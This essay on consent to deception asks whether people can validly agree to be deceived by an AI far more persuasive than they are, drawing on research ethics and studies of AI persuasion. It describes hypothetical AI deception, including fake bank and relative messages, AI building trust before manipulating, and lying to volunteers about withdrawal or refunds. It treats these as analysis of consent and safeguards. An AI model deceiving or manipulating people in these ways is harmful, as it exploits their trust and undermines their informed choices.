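# Can people consent to being deceived by an AI that far outmatches them at persuasion?

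## Consenting to be deceived, and why unequal ability matters

People sometimes agree to be deceived. Volunteers sign up for psychology experiments knowing that the researchers may mislead them, and poker players sit down expecting bluffs. Deceiving someone normally wrongs her, and philosophers ask when her consent removes that wrong. The question takes a new form when the deceiver is an AI system that is much better at persuading people than they are at resisting it.

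Suppose a woman who worries about fraud asks the AI assistant she uses every day to deceive her over the coming month, without notice and at times it chooses. It might pose as her bank or invent a cousin stranded abroad. At the end of the month, it must tell her which messages were false. She is a competent adult, nobody has pressured her, and she chose the purpose herself. If anyone can consent to being deceived, it seems that she can.

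Researchers have already used a similar arrangement with an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), they told the AI in its prompt that the user had signed a waiver accepting that it might lie, that the user would be debriefed (told afterwards about the deception, how it worked and why it was used), and that the user would suffer no other harm. They then authorised it to lie. The justification for lying there rests partly on the waiver and partly on the assurance that the user will suffer no other harm, which the woman with her month of fraud training does not have.

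### The terms

Deception here means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, which is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On this definition, a lie that nobody believes is not deception, and a true statement can deceive. Suppose Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that the man has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night, so her boyfriend wrongly concludes that she hasn't seen him. Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. Some say it is deception to hide a page of the newspaper so that somebody never learns of a distant earthquake, while others reply that this person is ignorant, not mistaken. In what follows, concealment counts as deception when it creates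 or sustains a false belief.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or not. A doctor can persuade a patient to exercise without deceiving him. Evidence that an AI persuades well therefore does not by itself show that it deceives well.

Here, manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, with or without false statements. No definition is generally accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds that the meaning varies by field, with deception or trickery as the common element. The definition used here is broader because it also covers exploiting a person's grief while telling her only the truth.

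Valid consent is agreement that makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person. Manipulating someone into agreeing can make their consent invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people commonly think manipulation undermines the validity of consent, and that medical ethicists often require a patient's consent to be free of it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* calls for the United States to ban persuasive AI in research on human subjects. If the assistant had talked the woman into her month of training, her consent would be suspect even before it sent the first false message. We assume here that it did not, and that the idea was hers.

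The course's good purpose is not enough to justify deceiving the woman, so the justification has to rest on her consent. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that even benign persuasion raises ethical problems if it bypasses reasoning or consent. It also warns that routine reliance on persuasive systems may erode people's own judgement, which would work against the aim of a course in spotting fraud.

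### Whether anyone can assent to a deception

An objection from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy holds that people cannot consent to being deceived. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, derives it from his Formula of Humanity, the principle that one must treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Kant says that when a man borrows money on a false promise, the lender cannot possibly assent to such treatment, and Korsgaard takes the "cannot" literally. The lender might not mind being deceived, but to assent to what someone is doing to you, you must know what is going on and have some power over it, and a successful deception removes the knowledge.

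If the lender sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, because she wants the borrower to have it, she has still not accepted a false promise. Her knowledge changes the transaction. She has made a gift if she says openly that she knows, and she is only pretending to accept the promise if she keeps quiet. More generally, a person can assent to an act only if that same act could still be taking place when she knew about it and could stop it. Lying fails this test, because a lie "only deceives when the other does not know that it is a lie". If the trainee recognises the false message from the bank, she has not been deceived, and if she does not recognise it, she is in no position to agree to it.

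The natural reply is that she can consent in advance. On the first of the month she agrees to a kind of deception without knowing the specific instance, which the bioethicist David Wendler calls second-order consent. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined lying so that nobody can lie to a person who has given "express Consent" to hear untruths, because that person has given up the right to judge those matters for himself. Critics find such definitions lax because they shield some deceptive untruths from censure by not counting them as lies. But even someone who rejects Grotius's definition can accept that the woman's consent may allow the AI to lie to her without wronging her.

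Korsgaard considers the reply in a footnote and is largely unconvinced. She grants that people can easily agree to remain uninformed. For example, a patient can tell her doctor to keep a fatal diagnosis from her even if she asks. But if she does ask, she can't be certain that the answer is true. Someone who has agreed to be lied to in general, rather than about a particular subject, may also stop trusting the liar, in which case the agreement prevents the deception it was meant to permit.

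This is a doubt about whether the deception would work, and it is weaker for fraud training than for the doctor. The deception doesn't depend on the woman trusting the AI, because the message appears to come from her bank, which she does trust. Most of her messages that month are also genuine, so it would be tiresome to stay suspicious of all of them. Elsewhere in the essay, Korsgaard uses Kant's test of publicity, which is whether you can announce your intention in advance without defeating your purpose. The fraud exercise passes because the announcement covers the kind of deception and the month, but not the message or the hour, and any wariness it causes serves the purpose of the exercise.

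The reply also partly meets Korsgaard's own two conditions. The woman has power over the proceedings if she can call them off. She knows only what kind of deception to expect, and the value of knowing this depends on how much it leaves open. The warning "Someone will try to sell you a fake ticket for £10" leaves very little open, whereas "A system that has read all your correspondence will spend a month getting you to believe whatever it can" leaves open nearly everything that matters. So she can assent, but it is unclear how much she must know for her assent to count.

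### The argument from unequal ability

One answer is that she must be able to estimate, at least roughly, how likely she is to be deceived and how much harm that would do.

1. Consent makes a deception permissible only if the person can gauge the risk.
2. To gauge the risk, she needs either a fair forecast of her own susceptibility or a limit on what the deception can cost her.
3. A deceiver who is far better at persuading and modelling people than she is at noticing and resisting spoils the forecast.
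4. Deception hides the errors that would correct the forecast.
5. Therefore, against such a deceiver and without a limit on the cost, her consent does not make the deception permissible.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that different authors made for their own purposes. The first premise has Kantian roots. Wright (2019), in a dissertation on the duty of truthfulness, argues that consent has authority only if it is informed and uncoerced, and Korsgaard's requirement of knowledge points the same way. Neither equates being informed with being able to estimate a risk. The reconstruction adds that step, and a follower of Grotius would reject it, because on his view a person who expressly consents has given up the right, however badly she has estimated what may follow. One might also object that people often consent to things whose risks they cannot estimate, such as marriage. But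 a deceiver, unlike a spouse, is expected to work at making the estimate wrong, which seems reason enough to ask more of consent to deception than of consent in general.

The fourth premise follows from Korsgaard's remark about lies. Unlike a driver who misjudges a bend, a person who believes a lie does not find out at once. An evening on which somebody deceived her seems to her the same as one on which nobody tried. The frauds she remembers spotting are the clumsy ones, so her record makes her seem better at detecting deception than she is. Some deceptions do surface later, when the money is gone, and a debriefing exposes the rest. A short trial with a debriefing might therefore help her predict how she would fare before the real month began, but the prediction would be fair only if the AI tried as hard in the trial as it would afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*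 (2025) describes how an AI might build up significant trust with a person before it begins to manipulate her, and she would learn little from a trial that ended before that point.

The same work supports the third premise with the analogy that superhuman persuasion would resemble an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interest. The analogy supports the premise about forecasting, because a child cannot tell in advance what an adult could talk her into. It does not show that adults facing an AI lack competence the way children do. The woman's judgement is sound, but her experience has not prepared her for this opponent.

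Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) make a closely related argument about robots in *Knowledge Isn't Power*. They ask whether people can give informed consent to dealing with social robots, machines that smile or hesitate in order to trigger human social responses. Writing from a Canadian legal perspective, they give two reasons for something like the third premise. First, people cannot see what the machine can do. A sales robot could track a customer's facial movements with high-speed cameras and search her public social media while showing her only a pleasant face. Second, knowing may not help. In one experiment they cite, participants were told that they could quit a dull task at any time, yet nearly half carried on when a robot prodded them. The experiment is weaker support than it sounds, since Berzuk and colleagues themselves cite it as an example of work staged to exaggerate the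 effect.

They concede that social robots may seem simply incompatible with informed consent, but they do not conclude that consent fails, objecting that this view gives designers little to go on. They recommend making the robot's deceptive nature as plain as possible and confining false impressions to matters with little bearing on the user's decision. The second recommendation resembles the limit on cost in the second premise. But they discuss consent to interacting with a robot, not consent to being deceived, and they stress that physical robots affect people more strongly than agents on a screen, such as the one the fraud trainee deals with.

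Berzuk and colleagues also discuss the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between three kinds of robot deception. A robot can deceive people about the outside world, feign a capacity it lacks, or hide a capacity it has. Danaher thinks hiding a capacity is the worst of the three, because it exploits people who have lowered their guard. The trainee agreed to falsehoods about the world, such as a fake bank warning. If the AI also hides how well it can imitate her sister's writing style, it has hidden a fact on which her forecast depended, and her agreement doesn't seem to cover that.

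### Four gaps

The phrase "far better at persuading" combines four gaps that would take different measures to close. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early survey of the subject, provides much of the material here and gives reasons why AI systems might persuade better than people do.

The AI is better than the person at finding the right thing to say to them at a given moment, as an adult is better than a child. The only obvious way to narrow this gap is to use a weaker system.

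Speed and volume give an AI an advantage separate from its skill at persuasion. It can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will persuade best, as a politician might with a team of speechwriters. It also does not tire, so Burtell and Woodside thought it might be suited to long conversations such as police interrogations. An AI can check in with a patient as often as works best, while months may pass between visits to a doctor. Limiting the number of messages would remove much of this advantage without reducing the AI's skill.

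The assistant may also have years of the woman's correspondence, while she knows almost nothing about how it chooses its words. Berzuk and colleagues cite a result in which a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by choosing a script that matched their cultural background. This shows that even a little information about a person can help in persuading them, though the result involved a physical robot and does not show that tailoring makes lies more believable. The remedy here is to deny the AI access to her records for the month.

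The difference in how much practice the AI and the woman have had affects forecasting most directly. An AI can adjust its approach according to what worked on everyone else, and may have had more such conversations than the most experienced professional. The woman can learn only from her own life, and she never noticed the deceptions that succeeded. But the AI's practice also leaves a record, and the objection to the third premise is strongest here.

 

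If independent testers had tried the system she will face on several hundred people like her and counted how many it deceived, she could forecast her own risk from their figures instead of her own experience, and the argument would no longer apply. The testers would have to measure deception rather than persuasion, and give the system the same access to participants' records that it will have to hers.

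Burtell and Woodside also gave reasons why AI might be less persuasive. It has no body language or first-hand experience to draw on, and people often distrust new technology, although they may just as well trust a machine more than a person. In 2023 the arguments on both sides were conjecture. Experimenters have since compared AI's persuasiveness with that of champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but those comparisons don't settle how well an AI can deceive someone who expects it to try.

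### What a limit on the loss does

If the forecast is poor, the cost can still be small. In the simplest form:

expected cost = chance of being taken in × loss if taken in

Suppose the woman can say only that her chance of being taken in lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6. The figures are for illustration.

| Most she can lose | Expected cost at 0.1 | Expected cost at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £1 | £6 |
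| £10,000 | £1,000 | £6,000 |

She is equally ignorant in both rows, and the higher figure is six times the lower in each. But the two figures differ by £5 when £10 is at stake, and by £5,000 when £10,000 is at stake. Under the £10 limit she does not need the forecast, because she loses only £10 even if the AI is certain to succeed. This is why the second premise includes a limit on the cost as an alternative to knowing one's own susceptibility.

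The AI can make many attempts in a month, so the gap in volume also affects the calculation. If it makes ten independent attempts, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Repetition alone raises the chance from the bottom of her range to above the top. Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification, since she may grow warier and the AI may learn from its failures. Either way, the limit has to apply to the whole month, because a limit of £10 per message would put £100 at risk over ten messages.

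A loss cap must also be fixed beforehand and enforced by something other than the deceiver's word. The assistant's promise that she will never lose more than £10 is not enough, because she has just authorised it to lie to her. A transfer limit enforced by her bank qualifies, because it does not depend on anything the assistant tells her. Such caps work well for money, but not for a secret she gives away during the month or a suspicion about her sister that remains after the debriefing.

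## Research volunteers who agree in advance to be deceived

Research volunteers seldom stand to lose money, so the harms they face are usually ones that a spending limit cannot prevent. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (Wendler, 1996) introduces the term second-order consent in a proposal to psychologists and physicians for dealing with such harms. Wendler considers only deception meant to benefit science or other people, and treats deception for the person's own good as a different question. The fraud trainee's case ought to be easier because she stands to gain from the exercise, but unlike a research volunteer, she has no independent committee or anyone else looking after her interests.

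### Wendler's four conditions

The American Psychological Association's 1992 code allowed researchers to deceive people under three conditions. Wendler tightens two of these and adds a fourth:

1. The value of the study justifies the deception, and no effective method without deception is feasible.
2. Researchers never deceive volunteers about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, such as risks, discomfort or unpleasant emotional experiences.
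3. Researchers explain the deception as early as they can, and at the latest when the research ends.
4. Volunteers learn before they enrol that the study uses deception.

The code ruled out deception only where an "equally effective" honest method existed. Wendler drops "equally" because a slightly weaker honest study may be better than a strong deceptive one. The code also protected people only from deception about "significant" aspects of a study, and he drops that word too. He counts as a risk any chance that the study will go against the volunteer's wishes, including moral and religious ones. For example, someone may not mind the procedure but still refuse to help with research on genetic differences between races.

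Under the fourth condition, volunteers read that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed some details of the study and will explain them afterwards. They also read that they may refuse for any reason, including a dislike of deception, and that nobody will hold it against them. Wendler chose the word "details" deliberately because the second condition forbids misdescribing anything that would matter to the volunteers' decision.

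He wrote a parallel statement for studies that mislead by leaving things out. On his account, silence deceives a person when her background assumptions would lead her to a false belief. For example, a patient who receives a capsule from a doctor assumes that it contains a drug. If the doctor has told her that it may be a placebo, she is only uncertain about what it contains.

### Why being deceived is itself a risk

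Wendler argues for the fourth condition even though the first three already keep researchers from hiding any relevant risk. The argument rests largely on a study of drinking by a researcher named Fleming. Alcoholics often give misleading answers when asked directly about alcohol, so Fleming mixed his questions about drinking with others about smoking, weight, exercise and drug use, and called the whole thing a general health questionnaire. Afterwards he told the patients about the deception and asked whether it had upset them and, if so, whether they would take part in such research again. A third were upset, and two thirds of those said they would still take part again. Fleming concluded that the deception was acceptable.

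Wendler focuses on the patients who objected. About six of the 54 patients, or one in nine, were upset enough to refuse any further part in such research. Yet the patients had known the procedures and the ordinary risks, and Fleming had misled them only about which of their answers interested him. Wendler infers that many of the objectors minded the deception itself. This is plausible but uncertain, because the sample was small and some of them may have minded that the topic was alcohol.

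If some people do mind deception in itself, the psychologists' code contradicted itself. It forbade researchers to conceal unpleasant emotional experiences from volunteers, but it also required a debriefing, which would upset some volunteers by revealing that they had been deceived. Warning volunteers beforehand that they may be deceived removes the contradiction, because people who would mind can decline to take part.

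A warning also lets volunteers mention unusual concerns that nobody else could guess. In Don Cherek's study of aggression, people typed to collect points and believed that an opponent at another computer was stealing some of them. There was no opponent, and the program subtracted the points. A volunteer who objected to computer games on religious grounds would have had no reason to say so, because she thought she was playing against a person.

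### Who estimates the risk

Under these conditions, the volunteer estimates very little and only has to decide whether she minds being deceived. A review committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) has to approve the study before it begins, and Wendler describes how researchers should assess the risks. They start from what they know about the individuals who will enrol. If they know nothing about those individuals, they consider the class of people, such as patients with Alzheimer's disease. If they know nothing about either, they ask what a reasonable person would regard as a harm.

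Even this depends on a forecast, since Wendler admits to assuming that subjects "accurately gauge" how much being deceived will bother them. He worries that the prospect of deception may frighten people more than the deception itself would hurt them, in which case the warning would drive volunteers away needlessly. With a highly persuasive AI, the opposite mistake seems more likely, because people who picture a clumsy trick may agree too readily.

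Wendler at first left a committee's approval out of his statement because he feared that mentioning it would make people imagine risks that didn't exist, though he later accepted that it might help. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) includes it. Volunteers would read that an independent ethics committee has determined that the form "accurately describes the major risks and benefits of the study". The paper uses the term "authorised deception" for this arrangement.

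Because of that sentence, the volunteer can rely on a risk estimate from people who are not deceiving her, and who can refuse a study that might seriously harm her. According to the argument from unequal ability, valid consent requires a fair forecast or a limit on the loss, and a competent committee can partly provide both. So deceptive research with a proper committee is consistent with the argument. It shows how consent can be valid when the person giving it could not have worked out the risk alone.

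Telling volunteers to expect deception may not improve their judgement much. Miller and colleagues report two experiments with psychology students. In one, researchers falsely told students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks. Students who had first heard that a few experiments use deception were as anxious as the others, judging by their own reports, pulse and breathing. In the other, 68 students read transcripts of a rape trial and received either true or false information about the verdict. Half had read that the researchers might deliberately misinform them, but this made no difference to how they assigned responsibility.

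Miller and colleagues welcome these results, because wary volunteers would spoil the data. But the results also mean that the warnings did not visibly protect the volunteers. The evidence is weak, because psychology students often know that experimenters deceive people, so the unwarned students may have been on their guard too.

Miller and colleagues also consider who does the deceiving. In one placebo study, researchers told 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome that they were testing four drugs proven to affect pain, when they were really testing two forms of a single drug and two placebos. The gastroenterologist who carried out the study was the women's regular doctor. Miller and colleagues think that even authorised deception is hard to defend in such a case, because a patient is entitled to honesty from her own doctor and someone else could have done the procedure. The same reasoning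 counts against the fraud trainee's choice of her everyday assistant to deceive her, because she relies on it for honest answers about other things and a separate system could send the false messages.

### What a volunteer must understand

The argument from unequal ability depends on the premise that valid consent requires a person to gauge the risk. Evidence from clinical research suggests that this requirement is too strict. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined trials. In the survey, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment on trial had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If consent requires a roughly correct estimate of risk, many of these patients never validly consented, and much cancer research wronged its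 participants.

Millum and Bromwich conclude that consent requires less understanding than that. In their earlier *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, they argue that a person must understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. The fraud trainee easily meets the first two requirements, and she meets the third if she and the people running the exercise share an understanding of what she is permitting. None of these requirements involves knowing how likely she is to be deceived.

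If Millum and Bromwich are right, the premise that a volunteer must understand enough to gauge the risk is false. But they also place a separate duty on whoever asks for her consent, who must disclose any information they have if they have reason to think it relevant and she would reasonably expect to receive it. In their view, withholding that information illegitimately controls her decision.

They argue for this with a pair of cases. Two volunteers each hear that a drug has risks A and B and may have unknown risks. The first volunteer's researcher has told him everything she knows. The second volunteer's researcher also knows of risk C but doesn't mention it. Both volunteers understand the same things, yet only the first has validly consented, so the difference must lie in what the researcher did.

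Suppose C is the fact that an AI deceives six in ten people like the trainee. The company that runs the AI may well have that figure or could get it from the system's records. The figure is relevant to her decision, she would expect to hear it, and telling her would reveal nothing about any particular lie. If the company knows the figure and withholds it, her consent is not valid. The unequal ability still matters because it gives the stronger party a duty to disclose, whereas the original argument treated it as a defect in the weaker party.

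A company could try to avoid the duty by never measuring how well its system deceives. That would fail under Millum and Bromwich's first case, where consent to an unknown risk is valid only if the researcher's ignorance is not negligent. A drug trial exists to discover risks that nobody could have known earlier, whereas a company that lets a system deceive its customers could have tested how often the deception succeeds.

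The requirement that the trainee know what she is consenting to is also stricter than it first seems. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes a patient called Vincent who lets his doctor put a needle into his arm. He pictures the sort used for drawing blood, but she means the much wider one used for a muscle biopsy, and he would have refused had he known. The doctor plausibly did nothing wrong if she had no reason to suspect his mistake. A system that models people very well would often have such a reason. If the trainee pictures a badly spelt email while the system plans a phone call in her sister's voice, its operators will find it harder to claim an innocent misunderstanding, because the system is good at predicting what she has in mind.

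The disagreement over the premise fits a distinction in Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* between accounts of consent based on duties and accounts based on awareness. On the first, a person's false belief spoils her consent if the other party breached a duty by causing it or failing to correct it. On the second, she must know certain things about an act to consent to it, whoever is to blame for her ignorance. Dougherty is writing about lies told to get consent to something else, such as sex or surgery, but the distinction also applies to people who agree to be lied to.

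The argument from unequal ability starts from what the person consenting is aware of. If consent depends on awareness, the trainee's inflated opinion of her own alertness can undermine her consent even if everyone has been candid with her. On a duty-based account, her mistake counts against the company only if the company should have corrected it. Dougherty describes a problem with each approach. Awareness-based accounts treat an innocent mistake the same as a planted one, which many people find hard to accept. Duty-based accounts need a way to distinguish minor duties from those so important that breaking them cancels consent. For research, Dougherty recommends starting from duties of disclosure, because a duty to disclose a risk brings with it duties not to deceive people about the risk and not to conceal it.

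This seems the better starting point for AI as well. It explains why the cancer patients' consent may stand despite their confusion, and it gives a company something definite to do. But a person who hears that six in ten people are deceived may still assume she is one of the other four. A loss cap protects her in that case too.

### What the rules now require

Few codes demand everything that Wendler asked for. The American Psychological Association's 2002 code, as Miller and colleagues quote it, still requires that the study's value justify the deception, that no effective honest method be feasible, and that researchers explain the deception afterwards. It does not require them to announce the deception beforehand. The 1992 code protected people from deception about significant aspects of a study that would affect their willingness to take part. The 2002 code instead forbids deceiving them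 about research that researchers can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. It also lets participants withdraw their data. *What do international ethics guidelines say in terms of the scope of medical research ethics?* collects checks for committees. One of them, close to Wendler's second condition, is that the researchers have withheld nothing that would lead a reasonable person to refuse.

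The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally funded research, comes closest to his fourth condition. Since its 2017 revision, it has exempted some brief, harmless behavioural studies from full committee review. A study that deceives people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agreed to take part knowing they would be misled or kept unaware. So American law recognises second-order consent, but mainly for studies it already treats as harmless, and it subjects those studies to less outside scrutiny.

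Deception is often incompatible with valid consent to research, but not always. A lie about the purpose of a questionnaire may not concern anything the volunteer needed to know, and if she has authorised it, her consent can still be valid. Other lies, such as one about side effects, do make consent invalid, so someone has to decide which kind a study involves. For riskier studies, however, people usually assume that deception always rules out valid consent. Since guidelines generally permit research without valid consent only when the risk is minimal, this assumption excludes riskier deceptive studies even if the volunteers would gladly agree.

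### A study with a highly persuasive AI

Suppose researchers want to know how often a highly persuasive AI can get people to believe a false warning about their bank account. Volunteers read Wendler's statement, and then the AI exchanges messages with each of them for a week.

The study fairly easily meets the condition about honest alternatives. An experiment on honest persuasion would not answer the question, and people who only play victims know they are acting.

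The ban on deceiving volunteers about anything relevant to their participation is much harder to satisfy. A committee could read Cherek's lie about the opponent and judge it in advance, but an AI composes its lies as it goes along. It might tell a volunteer that she has missed the deadline for withdrawing, or that the university will refund anything she loses, and either lie would affect her willingness to continue. The committee would be approving a system's behaviour instead of a script, so it would need measurements of that behaviour.

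Judging the risk of such a study requires knowing how many people similar to the volunteers the AI deceives under the same conditions, and what those people then do. The worst outcomes matter more here than the average, and small trials reveal little about rare disasters. If 300 people go through a pilot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a study of 5,000 volunteers might seriously harm 50.

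The committee would need transcripts to count how often the AI lied about risks or the right to withdraw. It would also need to question people a few weeks after the debriefing to find out how many still half believed the warning. Fleming's question about taking part again would be worth asking too, although Wendler expects the answers to understate the harm because people dislike seeing themselves as victims.

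To help assess the argument from unequal ability, the researchers could also ask each volunteer before the week begins how likely she is to be deceived, then compare the answers with what happens. If the volunteers' average estimate is 10% and the AI deceives half of them, they did not learn what they needed to know from being told that the study "uses deception". The researchers could then give the next group the true figure and see whether their estimates improve. If the estimates stay at 10%, the researchers have met their duty to disclose, but the disclosure hasn't helped the volunteers predict their own risk, and they still need a limit on what they can lose.

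The first pilot would deceive people before anyone knew the risk. Wendler raises a similar objection to assessing the harm of deception afterward, because researchers would have to run each study once to learn whether they should have run it. Following the model of drug trials, researchers can tell the first volunteers that nobody knows the risks and keep the possible losses very small. For instance, the AI could lie about an invented account that holds play money. If that goes well, researchers can raise the stakes gradually. But people may be careless with play money, so the early results might not predict how they would behave with their own.

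Debriefing also needs to change. The AI should not conduct it, because a volunteer who has just learned that the AI lied to her all week has no reason to accept its account of which messages were false. A person working from a complete record could do it instead. Even a good debriefing has limits. Miller and colleagues compare it to compensation for negligence, which makes up for some of the damage but does not cancel the infringement of the person's rights. Only agreement beforehand can do that, so it matters how researchers obtain it.

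### When the persuader obtains the consent

In a 2023 piece for the Petrie-Flom Center, the law professor Jennifer Bard called for a ban on using persuasive AI to obtain consent for research. She was concerned about drug companies, which struggle to recruit enough patients and have a lot of money at stake. An AI could seek consent through an avatar that looks and talks like a prominent scientist for one patient and a film star for another. It could also copy the patient's mannerisms. Bard argues that nobody would allow a human recruiter to do these things.

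Her proposal concerns an earlier stage than the bank study, in which volunteers decide whether to take part before they meet the AI. A committee's estimate of the risk can therefore make up for the volunteers' own poor estimate. If the AI also persuades them to take part, an accurate estimate on the form may not influence their decision. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the consent could then fail even though the volunteers understood all three of the required things, because consent must also be free of illegitimate control.

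Bard offers limited evidence. She cites a program from 2022 that, over a series of interactions, trained people to prefer an option the researchers had picked in advance. The program steered people's choices, but it involved no medical trial and, as she describes it, no false statements. Human recruiters also steer people. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) discuss a doctor whose colleague suggests using patients' respect for the medical profession to get them to enrol, and they ask how much of this is acceptable.

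Bard's better argument is that committees must approve in advance everything researchers show to potential participants, which they cannot do if the AI rewrites its material for each person during the conversation. This argument applies however persuasive the AI is. She adds that participants cannot waive the protection that research law gives them, so a patient's willingness to be recruited by an avatar would not be enough to permit it. The bank study could comply and still measure everything it was designed to measure. A person with no stake in enrolment would go through a fixed form with each volunteer, and the AI would send its first message only after the volunteer had signed.

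## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The argument from unequal ability assumes an AI that is far better at persuading people than they are at resisting it. The most direct evidence on how well current systems persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In four experiments, AI systems competed against laypeople, tournament winners, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not ask the AI to plant false beliefs, so the results concern persuasion rather than deception.

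### The contests

In the first three experiments, each participant read one of ten British policy proposals and rated her agreement from 0 to 100. She then exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for the proposal, and rated her agreement again. The partner was either a person or an AI, and nobody told her which. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

Some participants instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. These control chats were used to measure how much ratings can drift for reasons other than persuasion. The persuasive effect is the average final rating after a persuasive conversation minus the average after a control chat, adjusted for participants' initial ratings. If the adjusted averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp).

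To motivate the human experts, the researchers awarded prizes of between £250 and £1,000 to the four most persuasive people in each expert group. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The tournament winners had come through four elimination rounds that began with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers, who raise funds for a living, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

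| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 percentage points. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

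These averages could hide a few people who are as persuasive as the AI, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 pp, and the highest was 9.9 pp. Because each person had few conversations, the method pulls their estimate towards the group average, which makes outliers rarer. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance alone. A human who can match the AI may exist, but there is no evidence of one in these data.

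Some features of the setting helped the AI. The contest was text-only, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces. Humans could not paste in prepared passages or type while they waited for a reply. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might have persuaded them better than any of the experts. AI companies have since replaced many of the models, though newer models are not always more persuasive.

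### Donations and signatures

Fraud victims usually lose money through their own actions, so evidence about actions is closer to the trainee's risk than evidence about opinions. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or about 7p, and the AI raised it by 21.3 points. The AI's 14.7-point lead came both from more people giving and from donors giving more.

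The stakes were tiny. Someone who gives away 21p of a pound she has just received would not necessarily hand over her savings. She also knew what she was paying for, unlike the victim of a fake bank message.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so the results don't show whether the AI was better than a person.

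In the petition experiments, changing minds and prompting action also proved to be different skills. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition was almost unrelated to the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Signing rose mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause. This makes it harder for a person to predict how she would respond to an AI's persuasion. The fraud trainee could be right that nobody will argue her out of her opinions, but still underestimate how easily a message could get her to do something she already half wants to do, such as help a cousin in trouble.

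### Speed and volume

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI in two ways. First, they coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written. After the coaching they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 pp, down from 6.0 pp before the coaching. (The earlier lead is 6.0 pp here and 4.6 pp in the table because this comparison uses only the AI's results from the same experiment.)

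Second, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 pp, give or take about 1.7 pp. The slowed AI's conversations had as many turns as before, so the lead did not disappear because people stopped talking sooner.

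The likely explanation is the amount of information. At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Participants rated the slowed version much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but the drop in how understood they felt was only about half as large. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped about as much as true ones.

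The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, however. Judging from their figures, the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI, but the two tied. The researchers also changed speed and length together, so the result does not show which mattered more. Long, rapid messages may have worked partly by leaving people little time to think of objections.

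"Far better at persuading" can refer to several different abilities, and this evidence helps to separate them. In these conversations, the AI's advantage over champions came from speed and volume. When speed and length were equal, it was only as good as they were at finding the right thing to say. An ordinary person would still face a persuader with a champion's skill, but the gap in skill is smaller than the one between an adult and a child.

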